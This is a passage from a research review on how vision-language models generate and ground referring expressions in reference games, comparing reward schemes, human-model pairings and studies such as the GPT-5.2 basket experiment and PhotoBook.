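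*Referring Expression Generation in Visually Grounded Dialogue with Discourse-aware Comprehension Guiding* (Willemsen and Skantze, 2024) applies the same method to a vision-language model, IDEFICS, and to conversations about nine similar images. "The black one" may identify a phone only because someone has just mentioned its brand. Willemsen and Skantze therefore had another model expand each candidate into a full description, such as "the black nokia", before scoring it against the images. People matched the selected expressions to the right image more often than those IDEFICS produced by taking the most probable word at each step.

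### Preferring the shortest message that works

Reranking requires a listener for every description the speaker produces. In Andreas and Klein's system, only the literal speaker's probability limited length, and it had very little weight. Vaduguru and colleagues moved the choice between descriptions into training and added a preference for shorter ones.

The researchers started from a version of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from 2025, that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. One copy played the speaker and another the listener in simulated repeated reference games. Each game had four images and 20 trials, and each image was the target five times. In each trial, the speaker wrote four alternative messages for the target, and the listener made a guess for each. The program then picked one message at random and added it, with the listener's guess, to the history both models saw in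 the next trial.

The four messages from each trial also supplied the training examples. Vaduguru and colleagues took the shortest message that had led to a correct guess and paired it, as the preferred message, with every message that was longer or had failed. Training then made the speaker more likely to produce the preferred message in each pair.

Suppose the speaker writes messages of 12, 9, 7 and 5 words, and the listener finds the target from all but the 5-word message. The 7-word message is the shortest that works, so it is preferred to the 12-word and 9-word messages, which are longer, and to the 5-word message, which failed. The method does not compare the 12-word and 9-word messages with each other. If all four messages had failed, the trial would have produced no training pairs.

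The pairing rule prefers messages that succeed and uses length only to choose among them, so it avoids having to decide how to weigh length against success, as a single numerical reward would require. The rule never compares a message with the one used for the same image in an earlier round, so the speaker gets no direct reward for shortening its descriptions as the game goes on. Any shortening has to arise because a brief message is more likely to work once the listener has seen earlier ones.

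Vaduguru and colleagues tested the trained speaker with human listeners, 63 for photographs and 60 for tangrams. Each person played one game with the trained speaker and one with a comparison speaker. With photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over the game while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In one photograph game, the speaker settled on a name for an image that left out its kites, which did not distinguish it from another image.

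By the last round, people also responded faster to this speaker than to any of the comparison speakers, including the standard instruction-trained version of Gemma. But when asked to compare the two speakers they had played with, people who had seen photographs showed no clear preference.

Two further versions of the speaker show why the training needs both conditions. In the example above, a speaker rewarded only for success would learn from three pairs, which prefer the 12-word, 9-word and 7-word messages to the 5-word one, so the longer message is preferred every time. In games with people, this speaker was more accurate than the main one, but its messages were much longer, grew by another 7% over the game, and did not become more successful. A speaker rewarded only for brevity would learn from six pairs, three of which prefer the 5-word message, even though it failed. Vaduguru and colleagues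 tested this speaker on photographs with a model listener, GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy fell almost to the chance level of 25%.

The tangram games also show a limit of the incentive argument. Gemma at first could not produce distinct descriptions for different tangrams, so the researchers had to use human-written descriptions to train the part of the model that processes images. Training a model to prefer short, successful messages would not have helped if it could not tell the figures apart. The effect also varied between models. Messages for photographs shortened by only 13% when the researchers applied the method to another open model, Pixtral-12B, without adjusting the training settings for it.

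### Rewards from a listener's gaze

A reward for success applies to the whole message, so it doesn't show which words helped. Wright and Suhr looked for a more detailed signal in where listeners look as they hear each word. If a listener's eyes reach the target at the third word, the remaining words may be unnecessary.

Recording people's eye movements throughout training would be slow, so Wright and Suhr first taught a copy of Molmo-7B to predict them. They used almost 17,000 existing recordings of people's gaze as they listened to RefCOCO expressions and looked at the photographs. They paired each word with the last point the person looked at before the next word began, allowing 200 milliseconds for hearing. On recordings kept out of training, the predicted gaze ended on the target 84.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an earlier gaze predictor.

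A second copy of Molmo then learned to be the speaker. It described an outlined object in a photograph, the listener model predicted a gaze point for each word, and a formula turned those points into a reward for each word. Training raised the probability of words with high rewards. A penalty kept the speaker close to the original Molmo. In one run without that penalty, the speaker's expressions shrank to one or two words or pieces of words.

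Wright and Suhr compared four reward functions:

- The last-fixation reward gives every word a point if the gaze ends on the target.
- The any-fixation reward gives every word a point if the gaze lands on the target at any time.
- The first-hit reward gives a point only to the words up to and including the one that first brings the gaze to the target. It also rewards stopping.
- The distance reward gives each word the share of the starting distance by which it brings the gaze closer to the target.

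Suppose the speaker says "man in pink shirt", and the gaze starts 100 pixels from the target. It is 60 pixels away after "man" and after "in", on the target after "pink", and 20 pixels away after "shirt". Before any rescaling, the rewards are:

| Reward | man | in | pink | shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last fixation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any fixation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First hit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
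| Distance | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The first two functions treat all words alike, so they do not discourage padding. The distance reward gives the speaker nothing for a word that leaves the gaze where it was and penalizes the speaker for a word that draws it away.

For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained other speakers with the ordinary Molmo as the listener. Molmo pointed at the object it identified from the expression, either once at the end or after every word. The table gives the results with human listeners, averaged over all four test sets.

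| Speaker | Success rate | Words | Seconds to click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, no further training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze listener, last fixation | 77.7% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze listener, any fixation | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze listener, first hit | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Gaze listener, distance | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Pointing listener, success only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Pointing listener, any hit | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
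| Pointing listener, first hit | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Pointing listener, distance | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract reports that success rose to 80.0% and length fell to 4.0 words, but different speakers achieved these results. The speaker that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words, and the one that used 4.0 words succeeded in 75.5% of trials, about as often as Molmo did before training.

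### The trade-off between success and length

Different rewards reduced the two best-known faults of these models. The distance reward with the gaze listener removed almost three-quarters of Molmo's words without lowering its success rate, so most of those words were unnecessary. The reward for success alone closed more than half of the gap between Molmo and people, but made the expressions almost three words longer.

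The success reward helped Molmo on all four test sets. The largest gain was on RefCOCO targets that were not people, where its success rate rose from 65.5% to 83.7%. On RefOI targets with others of the same kind nearby, the rate rose from 62.8% to 74.7%, which narrowed the gap with human performance from 22 points to 10. The distance reward raised the rate on these targets only to 64.3%, but with 3.6 words instead of 17.

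One of the researchers also checked 50 expressions from each of several speakers by hand. Molmo originally used an average of 13.4 unnecessary words per expression. The success reward increased this to 15.0, while the distance reward cut it to 3.3 but produced more ambiguous expressions. The speaker trained with the distance reward was also the only model that relied mainly on location, as people do. It described the bowl of sauce, which Molmo had described in detail, only as "Bottom-left".

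People's results show that the task itself does not force this trade-off. Some of it comes from the choice of reward. Wright and Suhr added a small penalty for each word to the success reward and tested the result with a model listener, Qwen2.5-VL. Success was 61.1% with 9.5 words, compared with 61.9% with 19.7 words when there was no penalty. The penalty cut the length by about half and lowered success by less than one percentage point. They did not repeat this test with human listeners.

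Another check suggests that the short expressions came from rewarding individual words rather than from the human gaze data itself. When the gaze listener predicted only the final fixation, the speaker that learned from it averaged 21.5 words, more than the speaker trained with the ordinary success reward.

Rewarding success doesn't always make messages longer. Wright and Suhr also trained two other models with this reward, again scoring them with Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5's messages grew from 6 words to 12, but those of PaliGemma, a smaller model, shrank from 3 words to about 1.6. Success increased in both cases. Whether messages grow or shrink seems to depend partly on how the model wrote before training.

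The listener used in training can also introduce new faults. When Wright and Suhr combined the distance reward with the pointing listener, the speaker began putting double spaces in more than half of its expressions, sometimes in the middle of a word. They suspect the extra spaces gave the listener model more chances to find the target. The spaces also disrupted the synthetic speech played to human listeners.

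### Learning from human partners

One way to avoid such habits is to let people provide the reward. *COGEN* (Gul and Artzi, 2024) did this with IDEFICS2-8B, which played one-shot games with online workers. Each game showed ten similar tangrams. Gul and Artzi first trained the model briefly on 104 successful games between people. It then played four rounds of games, as speaker in some and listener in others. After each of the first three rounds, Gul and Artzi retrained it on all the results so far, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

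Their full system connected speaking and listening in two ways. When the model correctly identified a tangram from a person's description, that description became a training example for speaking. When producing a description, the model generated several candidates and used its listening ability to choose among them, much as Andreas and Klein's system had.

Human listeners found the target from descriptions by Gul and Artzi's model in 52.0% of games in the first round and 78.1% in the fourth, by which time the model had played 7,500 games as speaker. A version without the two connections improved only from 48.5% to 61.0%. The listeners' own practice explains little of the gain, since the first-round model did only 2.6 points better when Gul and Artzi brought it back in the fourth round.

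The version without the connections learned only from its own descriptions, which became less like human language over time even as they worked better, while the full system's descriptions became more like people's. Both versions used fewer words by the end, although neither was rewarded for brevity. Descriptions that involved spatial relations remained a weakness. On other descriptions, the full system came close to human accuracy in the final round.

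### Trained specialists and general models

An obvious objection is that all these results come from models of modest size trained to play a particular game. They are little evidence of how a general model behaves when someone simply asks it to describe an object. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o as its users get it, so experiments with a retrained Gemma or Molmo can't change their results for that model.

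The objection is correct about default behaviour, but it is less convincing as a reply to the claim about causes, because some of the training added so little. The preference pairs for photographs contained only messages that Gemma had written itself, so it already behaved in the preferred way some of the time. In another of Wright and Suhr's tests, Molmo learned directly from human expressions. About 88 of them were enough to shorten its own expressions to an average of 3.3 words and raise its success with Qwen2.5-VL from 45.7% to 60.3%. So few short phrases are unlikely to have taught the model new visual abilities.

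The same test also counts against the strongest form of the view, that wrong incentives are the whole problem. When Molmo was trained on the full set of about 8,800 human expressions, its success rose only to 64.4%, while people's own expressions scored 89.0% with the same listener. If incentives were the whole problem, a model that had learned to copy people directly should have come much closer to them. Molmo learned to write as briefly as people do, but not to choose the right words as reliably. Incentives therefore explain these models' wordiness better than their ambiguity, although the success reward's effect on the harder RefOI photographs shows that incentives account for some of the ambiguity too.

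Gul and Artzi's experiment is harder to interpret because their model could learn from thousands of games what tangrams look like to people. Its 26-point gain may therefore come from new visual knowledge as well as better use of what it already knew.

Hua and colleagues provide the best evidence that this kind of training need not limit a model to the task it was trained on, though their models handled only text. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned more than once. When a character said "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later "the parade", the researchers trained their models to prefer the short form for the later mention. They also trained them to prefer the full form for the first mention, so that they would not shorten a name before anyone knew what it referred to.

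They then tested the models on tasks that were not in the training data. One was a repeated reference game with four cards, each naming a household object, in which the speaker had to describe one object without using any of the words on the cards. Gemma-2-9B's messages shrank by 26% over six rounds, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 14%. The model listener's accuracy improved over the same rounds. The original models had not become more efficient, and human speakers still did better than either trained model, ending at 17 characters.

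The second task was to answer questions from official documents, where a long name can be shortened after its first use. According to a GPT-4o judge, the trained Gemma was more concise than the original in 121 of 481 cases and less concise in 45, with most of the rest tied. The conciseness learned from television dialogue thus carried over to quite different uses. Scores on a broad test of general abilities hardly changed, rising by 0.2 points for Gemma and falling by 0.8 for Llama.

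The gaze rewards transferred less well from one model to another. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, LLaVA-1.5 scored 28.3% before training, 53.0% after training with the success reward, and 20.5% after training with the distance reward and the gaze listener. Wright and Suhr attribute the uneven results to differences between the models and to training settings they had chosen for Molmo and did not adjust.

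None of these studies trained a model as strong as the leading ones of late 2026. GPT-5.2's success in the basket game suggests that some general models can already refer successfully without being trained for the game. That result does not show whether the improvement came from better vision, better reasoning or a change in what the developers rewarded.

Developers may also have good reasons not to reward short, successful messages everywhere. Someone who cannot see a photograph may want details that would be unnecessary in a reference game. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a product. If its only objectives were to persuade the customer and to use few words, it could do well by leaving out important information.

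## The view that models coordinate without building common ground

The first two views judge a speaker by whether its message leads the listener to the right item. A third starts from Clark's account of reference as joint work, in which a correct choice is only part of success. A vision-language model could describe the item in full every time, as if it had never talked to the listener before. The listener could then choose correctly, but the pair would have done no joint work and built no common ground.

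Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, review two ideas from Clark and Brennan that explain why people talk as they do. The grounding criterion is that partners move on once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. The principle of least collaborative effort is that partners try to minimize their combined work. A rough description that the listener can ask about often takes less work than a perfect one, so the first exchange about an item may be long and messy. Later exchanges should take less work because the partners can reuse what they settled.

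A pair that is building common ground should need fewer words and turns over repeated rounds without losing accuracy. It should also keep the names it has agreed on and improve descriptions that caused confusion. First-round accuracy shows little of this. Even between people, listeners' replies made little difference in the first round of Hawkins and colleagues' tangram games, so the benefit of working together may appear mainly in later rounds.

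### People and GPT-5.2 matching baskets

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 89 pairs, with people and GPT-5.2 in every combination of speaker and listener. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 did well in its first round with human listeners, which counts against the first view.

The speaker saw twelve photographs of baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. The listener had the same twelve, mixed with six others, and put the twelve in the speaker's order. Both could type as much as they liked, ask questions and correct earlier choices. Each pair played four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time, and received feedback after every round. Human participants knew their partner would be either a person or an AI system, but not which.

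GPT-5.2 had the same task instructions as people, plus advice to be concise but informative, focus on what set each basket apart, and change any description its partner did not understand. Before each message, the model speaker had to list the baskets that looked similar and the features that distinguished them. It could also read the whole conversation so far. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning so that it would reply quickly.

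The table gives first-round accuracy and the average change per round, based on a straight line that Zeng and colleagues fitted to each measure. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Speaker and listener | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy | Change in words | Change in turns | Change in description words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −74.9 | −4.1 | −36.6 |
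| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −24.7 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) | −37.3 |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (n.s.) | −129.1 (n.s.) | −5.7 | −32.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +10.6 (n.s.) | −0.3 (n.s.) | −1.8 (n.s.) |

Human pairs behaved as Clark's account predicts. Their accuracy rose to over 90% by the fourth round while they wrote less, and more than half of the words in their descriptions came from the round before. By the third round, one pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, a name the listener had partly supplied. These were careful participants, since the researchers recruited experienced online workers and only 32 of the 53 pairs they had offered places for produced usable sessions.

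When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to people, the pairs began slightly ahead of the human pairs and then lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy a round. At that rate, a pair starting at 85% would fall to about 39% by the fourth round. The pairs used twice as many words as human pairs at the start, and their total did not fall significantly, although GPT-5.2's own descriptions became shorter, mostly between the first and second rounds. The descriptions' lexical overlap with the previous round began at the human level and then dropped, so the model kept introducing new words when it should have been reusing old ones.

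Two copies of GPT-5.2 scored 92.2%, 90.1%, 84.4% and 76.6% in successive rounds. In each round they took about 30 turns and wrote between 1,350 and 1,430 words, about three times as many as human pairs wrote in their first round. Their lexical overlap stayed at around 60%, but this is weak evidence of a conceptual pact, because long descriptions that hardly change from round to round will share most of their words anyway. The model listeners also tended to repeat the whole description and ask for confirmation, even when there was no doubt.

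Human speakers paired with a model listener had to work hardest, using more words and turns than any other pairing. One speaker described a rabbit-shaped basket and adopted the listener's detail about its little feet. By the fourth round the speaker wrote only "the front facing rabbit with feet", but the listener, GPT-5.2, mentioned the rabbit's red eyes again in its reply.

### A repair that failed

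The transcripts show how a model speaker could confuse a human listener. In one game, the target was a deep, rounded basket with a dark handle and a thin band under the rim, and another basket looked almost the same. The listener wrote that two baskets fitted the description and that one was lighter, with a wider band. GPT-5.2 told the listener to choose the darker basket with the narrower band, and the listener placed the right one.

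In the second round, GPT-5.2 described the basket in nearly the same words. It now called the band thin, but left out the comparison with the lighter basket that had solved the problem before. The listener had to ask about the band again, checking where it was, whether it had a zigzag pattern and whether the basket's body had tan rings, before placing the basket correctly. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead of this one. In the fourth, it described a rectangular basket with a rope handle. The listener objected that the rectangular basket was already in place. GPT-5.2 replied that in that case the placement was correct, and it never went back to find its mistake.

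A human pair had trouble with the same two baskets, and later one partner referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". That phrase doesn't describe how the basket looks, so it works only because both partners remember the earlier difficulty and each knows that the other does too.

Participants' ratings match the transcripts. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated human partners' adaptability at about 4.7 and GPT-5.2's at about 2.7. When asked whether the collaboration had improved, human listeners averaged 4.88 with a human partner and 2.12 with GPT-5.2. They were also good at recognising the model. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), human partners averaged about 77 and GPT-5.2 about 13.

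That recognition may have affected the results as well as the ratings. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed their partner was an AI system. Zeng and colleagues noticed that some listeners who at first asked GPT-5.2 questions later gave up. Accuracy may therefore have fallen partly because human partners stopped trying to fix problems, although GPT-5.2's earlier answers had given them reason to stop.

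### Losing track of the baskets

The fall in accuracy is not enough to establish Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of any ability to build common ground, because after the first round GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. If the third basket is due and the speaker perfectly describes the seventh, even an ideal listener will put the wrong basket in third place. This is a failure to keep track of the order, which is a different fault from describing badly or failing to adapt to a partner.

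The researchers name these ordering errors and the lack of settled names as causes of the steep fall with human listeners, but they do not report how many mistakes each caused. The ordering errors could also have lowered lexical overlap. If GPT-5.2 described the wrong basket, the measure would compare that description with the previous round's description of a different basket.

The set-up made it harder for the model to keep track of earlier rounds. People could remember what the baskets had looked like, but GPT-5.2 had only the text of those rounds, without the pictures being described. Its instructions also told it that feedback from the previous round showed different baskets, although the same twelve returned every time. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) restored the earlier pictures and revised the instructions in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential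 Communication*. With these changes, pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 stayed accurate but remained wordy unless told to shorten their descriptions.

The wordiness is therefore the more reliable finding. Whether it counts as a failure depends partly on who does the extra work. Repeating the full description takes the model little effort, and it is a safe policy if the earlier pictures are no longer available to it. But the principle of least collaborative effort concerns the combined effort of both partners, and a human listener has to read every word. So the case against GPT-5.2 is stronger when its partner is a person than when it is another copy of the model.

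Zeng and colleagues also tried other settings with pairs of models. They ran each setting at most twice, and one misplaced basket changes a round's accuracy by 8.3 points.

| Speaker and listener | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 pair, main study | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 pair, simpler prompt | 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 pair, low reasoning | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
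| GPT-5.2 pair, medium reasoning | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2 pair, high reasoning | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |

Accuracy did not rise steadily at any level of reasoning, which the researchers take as a lack of evidence for common ground. But a pair that begins with eleven or twelve baskets right has almost no room to improve. The final accuracy is at least as notable, since all three reasoning settings ended above 90% while the main study's pairs fell to 76.6%. With so few runs, the gap could be luck, but it would also fit the idea that switching off reasoning caused some of the tracking errors.

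Reasoning did not make the conversations much more economical. At the medium setting, the total word count rose from the first round to the fourth. At the high setting, it fell only from 1,981 to 1,809, although the descriptions themselves shrank from 663 words to 327. Reasoning also may not always prevent a decline in accuracy. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of GPT-5 made more errors in later rounds of a tangram game, even with high reasoning and access to earlier images.

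The mixed pairs are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50% in both arrangements, which suggests that GPT-5.2's better results with a copy of itself depended partly on the two being alike. The pairs with Claude Opus 4.5 got only 25% and 33% of the baskets right in the first round. A failure to use common ground from earlier rounds can't explain those scores, because there were no earlier rounds. Long descriptions didn't help either, since the pair with Claude Opus 4.5 as the speaker wrote almost 2,700 words in that round.

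### Similar scores from different conversations

The same contrast between outcome and process appears in older models playing a game called PhotoBook. Two partners each see a set of similar photographs and must talk to find out which ones they both have. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had three models each play 50 games with a copy of itself. Each player marked three photographs as common or different in each of three rounds, so a perfect score was 18 and guessing would average 9.

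| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.62 | 338 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 800 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.52 | 428 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.62 | 806 | 15.5 |

Guessing makes GPT-4.1 look closer to people on this scale than it is. If players guessed whenever they couldn't work out an answer, people worked out about 85% of the answers and GPT-4.1 about 67%. In the conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote about 55 words per turn, and people wrote fewer than five. People checked one detail at a time, while the models described each photograph at length and then waited for the partner to do the same.

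People and models also changed differently over the three rounds. People's scores rose as they used fewer words and turns, whereas the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell. People introduced fewer new words with each round, and this decline was steeper than any model's. Their descriptions also matched the photographs less closely over time, as measured by CLIPScore, but they kept finding the right answers. This makes sense if partners were relying on earlier descriptions and dropping details they no longer needed. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the human pattern, although it scored lower than GPT-4.1, the best-scoring model.

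Some of GPT-4.1's correct answers may have come from copying. The players sometimes revealed their answers before both had decided, and in 56 of 150 rounds the correct answers were the same for both players. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points out of 6 higher in those rounds than in the others, while people's scores hardly differed. Imai and colleagues call this score inflation. The difference could also arise because copying lowers scores when the correct answers differ, so GPT-4.1's total is not necessarily too high. Either way, some agreement between the players came from imitation rather than from understanding each other's descriptions. A revised prompt that told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, among other changes, reduced the difference to 0.26.

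Tangram games have produced a similar result with a wider range of models. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell tested five models in 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but pairs of models did not form comparable conventions.

### Asking for clarification and giving it

Poelitz and colleagues studied clarification and repair more directly, with 40 people who each worked with GPT-4.1. One partner, the helper, saw a pattern of four tiles and told the other, the worker, how to build it from a set of 24 tiles, many of them alike. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that used the same tiles in new patterns. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half of the pairs, the helper could see what the worker had built so far.

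Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board, as human pairs had in earlier research. But they did not improve from one puzzle to the next, with or without the shared view. Human pairs who lose sight of each other's work usually talk more to make up for it, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 made fewer clarifications and repairs when the helper could not see the board.

A possible reason appears in the chat logs. In one exchange, a worker placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 answered that it could not see the worker's progress and moved on to the next tile. It could have described the first tile in other words or asked the worker what it looked like. A person who gets an answer like this learns that asking is not worth the effort. When there was no shared view, GPT-4.1's instructions as helper also became shorter over successive puzzles, but the researchers attribute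 this to a lack of engagement in clarification, not to growing efficiency.

Another of their examples is less convincing. A human helper told GPT-4.1 to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle. The researchers describe this as forgetting a repair. But the pattern had changed between the puzzles and GPT-4.1 could not see the new one, so it could not be sure that the tile needed the same rotation again.

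The two partners' vocabulary also shows that the people did the adapting. GPT-4.1 kept repeating phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people moved to shorter ones such as "the checkerboard". When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it mentioned the tiles' code numbers, and some people adopted these in instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This is a kind of convention, but only the people changed their language to form it. The study had no human pairs solving the same puzzles, so its comparison with human conversation rests on earlier experiments. It also had only ten people in each combination of role and view.

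Outside reference games, models also tend to leave clarification to people. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, an analysis of three collections of text conversations, found that language models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites a similar 2024 finding by Pütz and Esposito that language models rarely start to repair a misunderstanding and typically rely on people to do so.

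Newer models do better when the task leads them to ask. Wang and Rambow tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 as listeners for dogs, baskets and tangrams, with GPT-5.4 answering their questions. In one condition, the listener received a full human description and could not reply. In another, it received only the least informative detail from that description and had to ask for the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 87.5% accurate with the full description and 89.0% accurate when it had to ask, so it must have obtained most of the missing information through dialogue. Four models did at least slightly better when they had to ask, and the other four did worse.

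All eight models did worse when they received no description and could ask only yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 56.7%. The models also revised fewer than 2% of their selections. Of the 49 revisions, 26 corrected a mistake, 5 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 18 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Reasoning helped mainly when the listener could ask questions. On tangrams, high reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 52.4% to 61.3% with questions allowed, but did not improve it without them. This is another reason to be cautious about the basket experiment, which relied on dialogue and had reasoning switched off.

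The quality of the speaker's answers mattered too. When Wang and Rambow replaced GPT-5.4 with a smaller Gemini model as the speaker, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for listeners who had started with a full description and by 3.5 points for those who had started with a single detail. Models can therefore answer questions well enough to help a partner. But the speaker in these tests had a human description to answer from, and the listener, not the speaker, detected that something was missing. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 failed to detect from a person's objection that it had described the wrong basket.

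## Do the distractors shape the message?

GPT-5.2 may have succeeded with the baskets either by comparing them or by describing each one at length. If it compared them, it was following instructions to list their distinguishing features before every message.

A speaker that compares the images mentions a detail because the distractors lack it. A speaker that writes captions mentions whatever stands out in the target, and succeeds if each distractor happens to lack at least one of those details. This is more likely when captions are long. If each distractor shares any given detail of the target with probability 1/2, independently of the other details and distractors, a caption with k details fits a particular distractor with probability (1/2)^k. It singles out the target from two distractors with probability (1 − (1/2)^k)², which is 25% for one detail, 77% for three and 94% for five.

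When the images are alike, a caption written without comparing them is less likely to single out the target by luck. If each distractor has a 90% chance of sharing each detail with the target, a caption with five details singles out the target only 17% of the time. A speaker that compares the images still needs only one detail that no distractor shares.

### A game with three images

Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding*, tested this with a one-shot game in which the same model played both speaker and listener. The speaker's prompt identified one of three images as the target and asked for a referring expression that described it and distinguished it from the other two. The next line began "Describe the target image." A model that gave this line more weight would write a caption, so the prompt may have encouraged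 the captioning that the game was designed to detect. The listener saw the same three images, possibly in another order, and answered "first", "second" or "third". Guessing would succeed in 33.3% of trials.

The images included photographs from ADE20K and DOCCI and computer-rendered arrangements of simple solids from CLEVR. In these sets, the researchers chose distractors that resembled the target, for example by belonging to the same category of scene. They also made pixel grids, some with regular patterns and some random, and boards covered with pentominoes, which are puzzle pieces made of five squares. Each set had 30 trials, so one trial changes a set's success rate by 3.3 percentage points. The table gives success rates for some of the models, averaged over six kinds of grid.

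| Model | ADE20K | DOCCI | CLEVR | Grids | Pentominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 97% | 100% | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-4V (November 2023) | 93% | 97% | 90% | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 43% | 83% | 40% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% | 53% | 33% | 46% | 30% |
| InternVL2-76B | 40% | 30% | 33% | 32% | 20% |

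All of these models were more than two years old by the end of 2026, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between the columns are still informative. GPT-4o made no mistakes in 90 trials with photographs and rendered scenes, although in RefOI it succeeded only about half the time when the photograph contained other objects of the same kind as the target. No model in the table did better than chance with pentominoes.

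Part of the difficulty with grids was visual. When the researchers typed the same grids as rows of characters, GPT-4o's average rose from 59% to 88%. But a speaker can succeed with a typed grid by reciting it row by row, without comparing it to the distractors.

The high scores with photographs surprised Hakimov and colleagues, so they read the transcripts. They concluded that the best models often succeeded because their descriptions were detailed enough to single out the target without reference to the other images. GPT-4V averaged 27 tokens per message and GPT-4o averaged 20, compared with 14 for Gemini and Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the highest success rate over all the trials, at 81%, so shorter messages could also succeed.

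The transcripts also contained very few negations such as "the one without cars". Negation suggests that the speaker is taking the distractors into account, because someone captioning a single street scene has little reason to mention cars that aren't there. Claude occasionally wrote such phrases.

### Swapping the distractors and changing their order

Hakimov and colleagues then kept the target the same and changed the distractors. They used one target from each of the three sources: a bedroom, a dog and a CLEVR scene. The distractors were other bedrooms, other dogs, and CLEVR scenes that shared as many objects as possible with the target. GPT-4o and GPT-4V both scored 100% on the bedroom and the dog, and 93% on the CLEVR scene. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on the bedroom and 20% on the dog, well below its results with varied targets.

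These scores are limited evidence because all 30 trials in a set had the same target. One good caption, written without looking at the distractors, could have succeeded in every trial. The low scores of Claude 3 Opus could likewise come from a single picture that it described badly or, as the listener, failed to recognise.

If a speaker chooses details to rule out the distractors, its message should change when the distractors do. The models' messages did change, but they also changed when Hakimov and colleagues showed the same three images in a different order. Order doesn't affect which details identify the target, so the changes in wording weren't evidence that the models had compared the images. The researchers concluded that they had no grounds to consider the expressions "more than very detailed descriptions".

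That conclusion leaves open whether the distractors had an effect. Reordering measures how much the wording varies for irrelevant reasons, and swapping the distractors might have changed the wording more than that, or in a more useful way. The paper gives no figures for the size of either change.

The game is part of clembench, a collection of dialogue games for testing models. clembench's *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents* still lists the game, and the developers keep adding new models to the leaderboard. No one seems to have published a repeat of the order test with models from 2025 or 2026, and a higher success rate alone wouldn't be a substitute for one.

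### How specific a caption is without distractors

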